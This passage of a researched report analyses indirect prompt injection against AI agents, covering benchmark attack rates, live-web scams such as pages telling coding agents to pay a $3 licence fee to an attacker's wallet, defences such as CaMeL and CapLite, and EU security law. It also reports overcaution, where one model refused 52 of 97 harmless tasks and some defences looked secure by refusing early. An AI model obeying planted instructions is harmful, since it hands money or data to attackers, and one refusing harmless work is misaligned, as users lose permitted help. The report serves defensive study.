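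By December 2026, the leading companies had newer models than any in these three tests. There is some evidence that newer models resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. According to INFUSE's AI judge, the attack success rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.4, less than half the rate for GPT-5. But the model with the highest success rate for attacks in INFUSE was also one of the newer ones, a small and cheap version of Gemini, so newer models are not always more resistant.

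A model with a perfect score, such as Anthropic reported for three newer models in August 2026, may still fail against some attacks. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent attempts without a failure, so a perfect score on 100 attempts is weak evidence against failure rates below 3%. The score also covers only the kinds of attack in the test.

### From success rates to expected losses

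A company that wants to estimate its losses needs to know how much of what its agents read is hostile. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside documents a day and one in 10,000 contains an attack suited to its task. It would meet about 37 attacks a year. At a success rate of 0.5%, one would succeed roughly every five and a half years, and at 8.5%, about three would succeed every year. If ten times as many documents were hostile, ten times as many attacks would succeed at either rate. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented for illustration, because no one has published a reliable one.

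Tests cannot measure how often attacks happen, because they begin with an attack already in front of the agent. Zhang and colleagues note that their attackers do not know what the user will ask, so in practice many false claims would never affect a decision. Their benchmark pairs each claim with a task in which it matters and measures the result.

### Attacks on live websites

Attackers have begun to put such text on real websites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In the first, a page posing as software documentation told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key, paid to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet, to fix an error. In the second, a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained text telling agents it was genuine. The attackers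 hid their instructions from human visitors and pushed the sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them.

Zscaler ran its own agent against the sites with 26 models, and four made the fraudulent payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrongly rated the false DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model made that mistake when it could compare the two sites. This fits the results from Amazon's benchmark, where the danger also comes from accepting a claim from a source with no authority to make it.

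These results show that people are trying the technique outside laboratories, but they don't measure how often it works there. Four in 26 is the share of models, not a 15% success rate for attacks in general. The payments took place in Zscaler's tests, and Mascellino mentions no real victim who lost money. The first site also tried to cheat human programmers, which suggests that its owners did not expect to make enough money from agents alone.

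Other security firms publish counts of hostile pages or blocked attempts, and Mascellino links to an earlier report of ten hidden texts researchers found in the wild. Zscaler and its competitors sell protection against the threats they count, so they have a reason to look hard and publicise what they find. A count also rises when a firm searches more pages, even if attackers are doing nothing new. It would be more useful to know how many pages the firm searched, how many agents visited the hostile ones, and how many of those agents followed the instructions on them.

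### The missing incidents

Prompt injection is less prominent in records of actual incidents. Practitioners put it first in OWASP's August 2026 list, but incident counts alone would have left it outside the top ten. This was the first edition to use incident data, and OWASP describes its research as "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents". According to ReversingLabs, which sells software security, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It classified 6,639 of them (86%), and the rest had too little detail.

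Coker quotes the OWASP report's explanation for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the report calls this a "defense effect". Invicti, which sells security testing, concludes that the low count means the defences are working.

OWASP's explanation could be true, since attacks on undefended models often succeed in tests and some defences reduce the success rate. But the same argument could be made about a low count for any feared risk, so it needs independent support. If defences are keeping the count low, most incidents should occur at the companies that defend least, and companies that defend well should have logged many blocked attempts. Evidence of either would make the explanation much stronger.

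Other parts of the list make the explanation less convincing. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of confidential data, yet Coker reports that practitioners' fears of leaks closely match the incident record. Effort alone evidently does not keep a risk out of the databases, though many leaks are accidents that defences against attackers would not stop. OWASP's Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, any effect of defences must come mainly from the systems around the models.

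Another difficulty is that a vulnerability database lists flaws in products, whether or not anyone has used them to attack a victim. EchoLeak has an entry even though no one is known to have stolen data with it. The number of entries tends to go up when researchers put more effort into finding flaws, so defensive work could raise this part of the count even while it reduces the number of successful attacks.

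A second possibility, for which there is more direct evidence, is that many attacks succeed without anyone noticing. Participants in the competition produced thousands of successful attacks, most of which had to leave no sign in the agent's answer. GPT-5 usually finished the user's work while also doing the attacker's. An inflated refund looks like an ordinary mistake or fraud, and the victim may never examine what the agent read.

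Even when victims notice an attack, it may end up in the wrong category, because many records describe the consequence rather than the cause. The records for EchoLeak and the altered Cline release do this, so someone sorting incidents by description could easily put both under other headings. The effect on OWASP's count depends on how its software treated records that could fit more than one category.

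Under-detection can only partly explain why so few cases are known, though. Data theft can go unnoticed for years, but companies usually notice when a large payment goes to the wrong place, and they investigate. If attackers were regularly emptying accounts through agents, more cases should have come to light by now.

The third possibility is that successful attacks really are rare, at least so far. Agents that can cause serious losses are fairly new. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with AI agents but only 23% were expanding their use. Criminals also have other methods that already work. The thieves who exported customer records through Salesloft's Drift used stolen tokens and did not need to mislead a model. The people behind the $3 licence fee seem more likely to have been trying out an idea than to have found a reliable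 source of income.

Few incidents are recorded, probably both because attacks are rare and because some go undetected. There is better evidence for each of these explanations than for the idea that defences are stopping attacks. If attacks are rare mainly because few agents yet handle money or sensitive files, they are likely to become more common as companies give agents more to do. In that case, or if most attacks go unnoticed, last year's incident count would be a poor guide to next year's risk.

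The count also leaves out severity, so a wrong answer from a chatbot and the theft of a customer database each count as one incident. Practitioners who ranked prompt injection first may have been thinking of how bad an attack could be as well as how often one occurs, in which case their vote contradicts the count less than it seems to. Invicti reports the opposite mismatch for misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which was near the top of the incident record.

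The companies that run agents for thousands of customers could do the most to establish how often attacks happen and how often they succeed. They can search their records for hostile text, check what the agent did after reading it, and publish the number of attacks and successes per million documents.

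## Which defences reduce the risk, and at what cost?

A company can make an attack less likely to succeed by training the model to rank instructions by source, marking outside content as data, or filtering out suspicious text. It can also limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds, by restricting its tools, isolating it, asking a person to approve its actions, or fixing its plan before it reads any outside text. Nearly all of these measures have drawbacks. They usually prevent the agent from completing some tasks, and often take extra time and money.

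### Making the model less likely to obey

Model makers train their models to give the system prompt the most authority, followed by the user and then the results of tool calls. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports a test of extra training of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The test used the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a popular benchmark in which agents handle office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. The attack success rate fell from 4.24% to 0.91%, and the model completed more of the users' tasks while under attack (31.8%, up from 24.9%). A further round of training cut successful attacks to zero but lost about half of the gain in completed tasks. Few attacks had worked even before the extra training, so this is weak evidence about a determined attacker, but it shows that security and usefulness can improve together.

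Training can also make a model too cautious. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a version of AgentDojo. They suspect the model associated the test environment with attacks. If so, it would refuse less often in ordinary work.

A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it can change what the model reads. Nguyen and colleagues compared five ways of doing this in their INFUSE benchmark. They used 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, so the attack success rates are much higher than in the benchmark as a whole.

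| Measure | What it does | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 58.2% |
| Instructional hardening | Tells the model not to obey instructions it finds in outside content | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | Mark where each piece of outside content begins and ends, and what kind of content it is | 25.7% |
| Rewording | Paraphrases outside content before the model reads it | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Screens content with a chat-safety filter | 43.8% |
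| Llama Guard | Screens content with a chat-safety filter | 44.0% |

Instructional hardening was the best single measure in this comparison and is one of the cheapest, since it only adds some text to the prompt. Its effect on usefulness depended on the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate rose by 42.4 percentage points, perhaps because the planted text no longer distracted the model, but Gemma 3 12B's fell by 16.9 points. Rewording made attacks more successful against two of the models. A company therefore has to test these measures on the model it uses and retest them when it changes models.

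The chat-safety filters did poorly because they were designed to catch dangers in conversations, such as a request for help with a crime. An instruction in a settings file to create a new administrator account doesn't look like that. Filters made specifically to detect prompt injection face a harder problem, which *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. The agent should not send anything if the user wanted a summary, but the instruction is legitimate if the user asked the agent to follow the document's instructions. A filter that receives only the document can't distinguish these cases.

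David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He thinks better of marking outside content, which he says can make injection harder but not impossible.

Filters and long defensive prompts also raise running costs, because the model (or a second model) has more to read and write. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that the defences that produced the most output also took the most time and energy. A company pays for this extra processing on every request, including the great majority that contain no attack.

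### Attacks written for the defence

Defences with near-zero failure rates in fixed tests have often failed adaptive testing, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. INFUSE used fixed attacks, so its 14.3% figure for instructional hardening may understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes by testing ten defences on five models. An AI model wrote new attacks and improved them over six rounds. It received only the success rate of each attempt, with no information about which defence it was facing. This attacker is realistic, though weaker than the one full adaptive testing assumes.

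PIGuard, a filter made to detect prompt injection, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the generated attacks succeeded. A buyer who saw only the result for fixed attacks would have greatly overestimated its protection. The generated attacks also succeeded more often than the fixed ones against two other filters, DataFilter (33.4% versus 12.6%) and ProtectAI (15.4% versus 7.2%). Without any defence, 52.4% of the generated attacks succeeded, so all three filters still reduced the risk.

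Two of the filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, also reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

Defences that restrict the agent's actions generally resisted attacks better. Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions for the task, kept the success rate of generated attacks to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini and lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT, which checks calls against a plan, kept the success rate to 6.4% but lowered task completion by 18 points. CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan in advance, was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completion of ordinary tasks on four of the five models.

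Ma and colleagues also found that the wording of the user's request affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard in place, generated attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request was completely specified, such as changing an address to a particular street and number. They succeeded 54.2% of the time when the request left the action open, such as doing everything on a to-do list, which lets anyone who can edit the list choose the action. Users can therefore lower the risk by naming the action, the recipient and the amount, but then they have to find those details themselves, which is often the work they wanted the agent to do.

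### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Some defences limit the damage even when an attack goes unrecognised. The simplest is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Another is isolation, which means running the agent in a closed environment, called a sandbox, with little or no access to the company's other systems.

Both defences can still fail. According to Poireault, the security researcher Ariel Fogel warns that lists of approved commands have sometimes made an attack easier, because they already included the commands the attacker needed. Fogel recommends monitoring that can stop an agent automatically, because an attack may take only minutes. David C adds that attackers will probably need several attempts to succeed, so a run of failed tool calls can be an early warning.

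Fogel also mentioned Meta's "rule of two", under which an agent acting without human approval should meet no more than two of Willison's three conditions for data theft in one session. The conditions are access to private data, exposure to outside content and a way to send data out. Fogel considers the rule useful but incomplete, because some attacks, such as deleting files, need only two of the conditions.

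### Matching privileges to the author

David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the recruitment system described earlier, a model reading a CV would have only the candidate's privileges. It could return a score to the recruiter, but it could not open other applicants' files or book an interview.

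An email assistant would lose most of its useful functions under this rule. A stranger can send the user a message but cannot do anything else in the user's accounts. While reading a stranger's message, the assistant could therefore summarise it and perhaps suggest a reply, but it could not look up the order a customer was asking about, attach a price list, accept a meeting or pay an invoice. With a colleague's message it could do more, such as open a folder the colleague can also open.

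The model would be even more restricted if it read the whole inbox at once, because it would have only the privileges that all the senders share. To tell the user what needs attention today, the system would have to process each message separately and then combine the results without letting one sender's text affect what the assistant did with another's.

The rule also requires the system to identify who wrote each piece of text. A colleague may forward a stranger's message, or an attacker may have taken over the colleague's account. Chang and colleagues point out that controls on untrusted sources do not stop attacks from trusted ones.

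Few people would buy an assistant that followed this rule strictly. But the user has the right to send files and accept meetings, and the assistant could safely do both on the user's behalf if the user's request alone determined its actions. This requires keeping the text of the emails away from the part of the system that decides what to do.

### CaMeL, step by step

In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model would take the user's request and control the tools, but never see outside text. A quarantined model would read the outside text but have no tools. In March 2025 *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich, introduced a more secure version called CaMeL.

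Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It does not see the notes.
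2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program finds the notes, gets the document's name and Bob's address from them, fetches the document and sends it to that address.
3. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source and a list of who may read them.
4. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the document's name and Bob's address. The interpreter checks that the address has the form of an email address, then stores both values with tags showing that they came from the notes.
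5. The interpreter fetches the document and tags it in the same way.
6. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a security policy, a piece of code that checks the recipient, the document and their tags. If the policy allows the message, the interpreter sends it. Otherwise the system refuses or asks the user.

Suppose a line hidden in the notes tells the assistant to delete the user's files. The program has no step that deletes anything, and the quarantined model cannot add one. A false address for Bob would be more dangerous, because the program sends the document to whatever address the quarantined model returns. Willison's original design had no protection against this. CaMeL tags the address as coming from the notes, so the policy can block the message unless the address is already trusted.

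CaMeL works only if its policies are right. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as Python functions that allow or deny a tool call. Someone has to write them for the company's tools and keep them up to date. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that the functions will become inconsistent in a large organisation with hundreds of tools. They also note that CaMeL does not check the answer it shows the user, so a misleading sentence in a document can still reach a summary and persuade the user to do something harmful.

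Chang and colleagues explain that tagging outside content does not by itself prevent memory poisoning, in which an agent saves a planted note and later treats it as trusted guidance. The system therefore also needs controls on what the agent saves and reuses.

### What CaMeL costs

In March 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security. They reported 77% in a later version of the paper, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. "Provable" means that the protection follows from the design, provided the policies are correct, rather than being inferred from the number of failed attacks.

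Later tests by other researchers confirm CaMeL's security but show a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with Progent and with a new defence, also called SecureClaw, that lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tests CaMeL and several other defences on 15 models, 13 of which have at most 12 billion parameters. Both papers use AgentDojo, but the rates are comparable only within each test.

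| Defence | Successful attacks, *SecureClaw* | Ordinary tasks completed, *SecureClaw* | Successful attacks, Xu and colleagues | Ordinary tasks completed, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7% | 59.4% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% | 4.9% | 43.8% |
| DRIFT | – | – | 1.5% | 35.7% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% | – | – |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 24.9% |
| CapLite | – | – | 0.0% | 28.1% |

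CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the first test and all but 20 of 13,935 in the second, but it completed fewer than a third of the ordinary tasks in each test.

Weak models are one reason CaMeL completes fewer tasks. CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program without seeing the data, and with the worst model in Xu and colleagues' test, 68% of attempts produced no program that would run. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies on a benchmark of industrial tasks for groups of agents. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

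CaMeL's policies also reduce the number of tasks it completes, and better models help less with this. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that, with four recent models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of AgentDojo's 21 workplace chat tasks without its policies, but only 4 to 6 with them. A company considering CaMeL should therefore check how often its agents need to send something to a recipient they found in outside text. If they rarely do, the loss may be much smaller than in these tests.

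Some defences deliberately limit what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers, from companies including IBM, Google and Microsoft, that recommends several designs. All of them stop an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks, because an attacker could make an unrestricted agent do anything it can do for its user. The designs suit companies that know in advance what their agents are for.

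Benchmarks may understate how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness. Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks use tasks that the user's request specifies completely, which favours defences that isolate or ignore outside text. Real agents often have to act on that text, for example by following a configuration file. When the researchers tested eight defences on such tasks, none was secure, useful and fast at the same time, and some seemed secure mainly because they refused early. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that DRIFT let no attacks through on four of their models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack. Buyers should always ask for both the attack success rate and the task completion rate under attack.

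CaMeL is also slow and expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, so the model bill would rise by a similar factor. In Xu and colleagues' test of mostly small models, CaMeL used about 94,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 28,000 without a defence. It also failed more often, which widened the gap in tokens per completed task. Under attack, CaMeL used about 344,000 tokens for each task it completed, compared with about 56,000 for the undefended agent.

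### Designs that followed

Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, a simpler and cheaper defence than CaMeL. The model decides which actions to take before it reads any outside text, and ordinary software allows an action only if the user's request states whom or what the action affects. For example, outside text cannot change the recipient or the amount if the user has written "pay Anna £50". When the request is only "pay the plumber", the system has to ask who that is.

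No attack succeeded against CapLite in 13,935 attempts, and it used 17,100 tokens per attempt, fewer than the undefended agent. But CapLite completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. It also doesn't control the wording of messages or of the final answer, so an attacker could still put false information into an email that goes to the right person.

The test also suggests that a small model should not write its own security rules. In Progent, DRIFT and a similar defence called IPIGuard, the agent's model writes the permissions or plan that software then enforces. Progent let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, IPIGuard on 13 and DRIFT on 11. Larger models in the same family did not write safer rules. CapLite avoids the problem by using fixed code to derive its rules from the tools' descriptions.

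CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do a lot of expensive work before a policy stops it. For example, a company might require its incident response team to approve any disconnection of a computer from the network. If the agent's plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL detects this only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer. CaMeLoT, from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before running any of it, rejects a plan that breaks a rule, and reports what the model needs to repair. It may also reject some safe plans, because it simplifies loops in the program to keep the check manageable.

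Groups of agents need further protection because CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically extend from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that even when CaMeL protected each agent, outside text could become a trusted instruction when one agent passed it to the next. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial benchmark, the extension reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points.

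The average combines very different results for different models. Without any defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. Still, a company that uses a strong model gets less measurable benefit from CaMeL on this benchmark, and the case for using it depends on how concerned the company is about attacks that the benchmark leaves out.

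Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a plan that covered whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a page that failed to load. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that any one run would not use. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A fixed plan stopped outside text from adding new actions, but misleading content could still steer the agent into the wrong branch. Policies help less here than with an email tool, because software can't judge a click without knowing what is on the screen.

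### What human approval can and cannot do

In many of these designs, a person decides when the software cannot. This stops some harm, because a user who sees that the assistant is about to send a sales forecast to an unfamiliar address can refuse, even if nobody has recognised an attack. A user's answers might also prevent some failures on ordinary tasks. In Xu and colleagues' test, nobody answered CapLite's requests for confirmation, and these accounted for 8% to 12% of its failures on such tasks.

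Human approval can become less reliable as people get tired of being asked. Willison worries that users who have to approve everything will start saying yes without thinking, and points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller make the same argument and cite earlier research on security fatigue. This is plausible, but none of them measured how often people wrongly approve an agent's actions, so it is hard to say how quickly the protection weakens.

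Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest asking for approval less often. An agent could read public or unrestricted internal data without approval. It would need a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files if any of the details came from an untrusted source. Sending email, transferring money and other external or irreversible actions would need stronger approval, with more than one proof of identity. This would help an agent that mostly reads and files documents, but it would help an email assistant much less because sending email is in the strictest category.

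Even attentive reviewers may lack the information they need. Chang and colleagues note that the screen may omit text that the agent received, and that reviewers may not understand the text they do see. Showing them the proposed action is therefore safer than asking them to inspect the source. The software should take the recipient, amount and file directly from the tool call, because the agent's summary may be misleading.

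Even an accurate display helps only if the person knows what it should show. Most people would notice a stranger's name on a message to their manager, but few would notice a wrong digit in a supplier's account number. In the refund example from Amazon's benchmark, an approver who saw only the inflated amount would have had no reason to object, because the correct amount was in the order record.

Approval also takes time. If an agent handles 500 refunds a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checks take more than four hours, and most end in approval. Ordinary software could compare each refund with the order record almost instantly and leave the person only the ones that don't match.

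## What security does European Union law require?

The European Union's main security laws set a general standard, usually that security must be "appropriate" to the risk. None of them specifies which defences to use against prompt injection, so companies must work out what the standard requires for a flaw nobody can fully remove. The AI Act contains the most specific duty, but that duty covers only some systems and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Laws on personal data, finance and essential services already apply to many of the same systems.

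### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Its security requirements cover high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider, which places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, must meet these requirements. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring how the system works.

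The recruitment system in the earlier sections is high-risk because it evaluates job applicants. Under Article 15(5), quoted in full in the European Commission's *Article 15*, such a system must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Indirect prompt injection fits this description well, since a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV is an outsider exploiting a weakness to change the result.

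A jailbreak is a less clear case, because the attacker has permission to use the system. A provider could argue that such a user is not an unauthorised third party. A regulator could reply that this permission does not cover subverting the system.

Article 15(5) also lists attacks that a provider's technical measures must address "where appropriate". The list does not name prompt injection. The law firm Lewis Silkin observes that the Act does little to explain the attacks it lists, so their scope is partly open to interpretation.

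| Attack listed in Article 15(5) | What it involves | Does it cover prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | Not on the Act's wording, because the hostile text arrives after training |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components used in training | No |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | Yes, on a natural reading |
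| Confidentiality attacks | Not defined in the article | Only when the injection exposes data |
| Model flaws | Not defined in the article | Yes, if the flaw is the model's failure to separate instructions from data |

The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), helps clarify these terms. Prompt injection fits its definition of model evasion better than its definition of an adversarial example. Model evasion covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes very different behaviour, such as a noise pattern that confuses image recognition, and a paragraph of instructions in an email is not a small change of this kind. The draft defines a model flaw as an exploited weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, which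 describes the cause of prompt injection rather than the attack itself.

The draft also extends the term "data poisoning" to documents that a system retrieves, which would include the false pages that misled systems in the PoisonedRAG experiment. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection as attacks in their own right, so the experts who wrote it evidently thought Article 15(5) covers both.

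Even if prompt injection were missing from the list of attacks in Article 15(5), a provider would still have to protect against it. The article requires measures that "include" those for the listed attacks, so the list is not exhaustive, and its opening requirement of resilience applies to any exploited weakness.

The verbs in Article 15(5) may have more practical effect than its list of attacks. Measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" the attacks. Training and filters help with prevention. Monitoring for failed tool calls can detect an attack, and an automatic stop is a response. Deleting a planted note from an agent's memory would help resolve one. Least privilege fits CEN-CENELEC's definition of a control, which is a measure that limits or contains the consequences. A provider that relied only on a filter would therefore address little of what the article requires.

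Harm that involves no attacker comes under Article 15(4), which deals with errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes the same distinction in technical terms, between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unexpected changes in a model's outputs. If an agent mistakes an innocent sentence in a covering letter for an instruction, the provider has to show that the system was "as resilient as possible". This sounds stricter than the "appropriate" security that Article 15 requires against a deliberate attack.

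### When Article 15 applies

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

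Machinery now follows a separate route. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these are also to apply by 2 August 2028.

Many systems already on the market will be exempt for longer. The Act's high-risk rules apply to a system placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending regulation, the date that counts is when the first unit was placed on the market, so a company can keep selling the same type and model under the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

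This exemption suits a product that stays the same for years better than it suits an agent. A recruitment system launched in 2027 may get a new language model, a new mailbox connection and several new tools within months. If the system could previously only score CVs, letting it send email looks like a significant design change, because it gives an attacker a way to get data out. Updating the model to a slightly newer version is harder to classify. A provider that wants to rely on the exemption should record every change and why it considered the change insignificant.

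### The most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act sets a separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose systemic risk. Their providers must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect it.

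Article 55 is mainly about protecting the model from people who might steal or misuse it. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, mention theft, leaks, unauthorised access and the circumvention of safety measures. Providers must also test their models against attack to find and reduce systemic risks, which might include jailbreaks that could help someone cause a catastrophe. However, meeting Article 55 does not by itself secure the agents that customers build with the model. A provider may protect its weights perfectly and still supply a model that follows an instruction hidden in a CV.

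### Duties that apply whatever the risk class

Most business agents are probably not high-risk under the AI Act, since they do things like sort mail, write code and answer customers. Four other laws may still set security requirements for them. A high-risk system has to comply with any of these laws that apply to it, as well as the AI Act.

| Law | Who it covers | Standard | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
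| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | An appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure | Since 2 August 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Anyone who processes personal data within the law's scope, for themselves or for others | Security appropriate to the risk to people | Since 25 May 2018 |
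| NIS2, Article 21 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors | Appropriate and proportionate measures | National laws were due by 17 October 2024 |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and most other financial companies | A sound framework for managing technology risk | Since 17 January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of connected hardware and software | Appropriate cybersecurity based on the risks, plus specific product requirements | 11 December 2027 for the main requirements |

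The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the most agents, because nearly every mailbox contains personal data. Article 32 requires a company to choose security measures by weighing the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. The risks include unauthorised changes to data as well as leaks, so an agent that replaces a customer's phone number on an attacker's instructions is a security problem even if no data gets out. The company must also test its measures regularly. These duties apply to both the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and any processor that handles the data on its behalf, such as a company that hosts the agent.

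NIS2 is a directive on the security of essential and important services, including energy, transport, health care, cloud computing and parts of manufacturing. National laws put it into effect, so a hospital in Spain must check Spanish law for its exact duties. Article 21 lists measures that include access control, incident handling and supply-chain security. Organisations must consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, which matters when an agent sends its whole context window through a reseller. Senior management must approve and oversee the measures.

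Financial companies follow the more detailed Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2's risk-management rules. A bank must limit access to what legitimate and approved functions require, which makes least privilege a legal duty. It must test the systems behind its critical or important functions at least once a year, and its board must set a tolerance for technology risk. A bank that rents a model remains fully responsible for its own compliance.

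The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. A browser extension or a downloadable coding assistant would usually count. An online service generally counts only if a product can't perform one of its functions without it. Manufacturers have a general duty to provide appropriate security. They must also meet specific requirements where these apply, such as secure default settings, a limited attack surface and measures that reduce the impact of an incident. These requirements would concern settings like the default approval mode in Claude for Chrome. Some reporting duties started earlier than the rest of the law, and deciding who counts as the manufacturer can be difficult; later sections cover both.

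Under a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that the Cyber Resilience Act also covers counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the recital on this rule, the product's declaration of conformity has to cover the Article 15 requirements, so a manufacturer cannot ignore AI-specific attacks. The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements start to apply nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to stand-alone systems.

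### What "appropriate" means for a flaw that cannot be removed

All these laws allow for some remaining risk, but they do not specify how much, or whether a company complies if it reduces the risk of prompt injection as far as it reasonably can. Article 15 does not apply yet, so no court has had to enforce it against a provider.

On one reading, documented risk reduction is enough. The provider identifies how hostile text could reach the system, chooses reasonable measures, tests them, and records why it accepts the remaining risk. A later successful attack does not by itself make the security inappropriate.

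The wording of the laws supports this. "Appropriate" security is less than perfect security, and Article 15(5) ties the measures to "the relevant circumstances and the risks". A requirement to eliminate prompt injection would in effect ban language models from high-risk uses, yet the legislature seems to expect such uses. The 2026 amendments include a list of codes for the AI systems an assessment body is competent to examine, with one code for generative AI and another for emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI".

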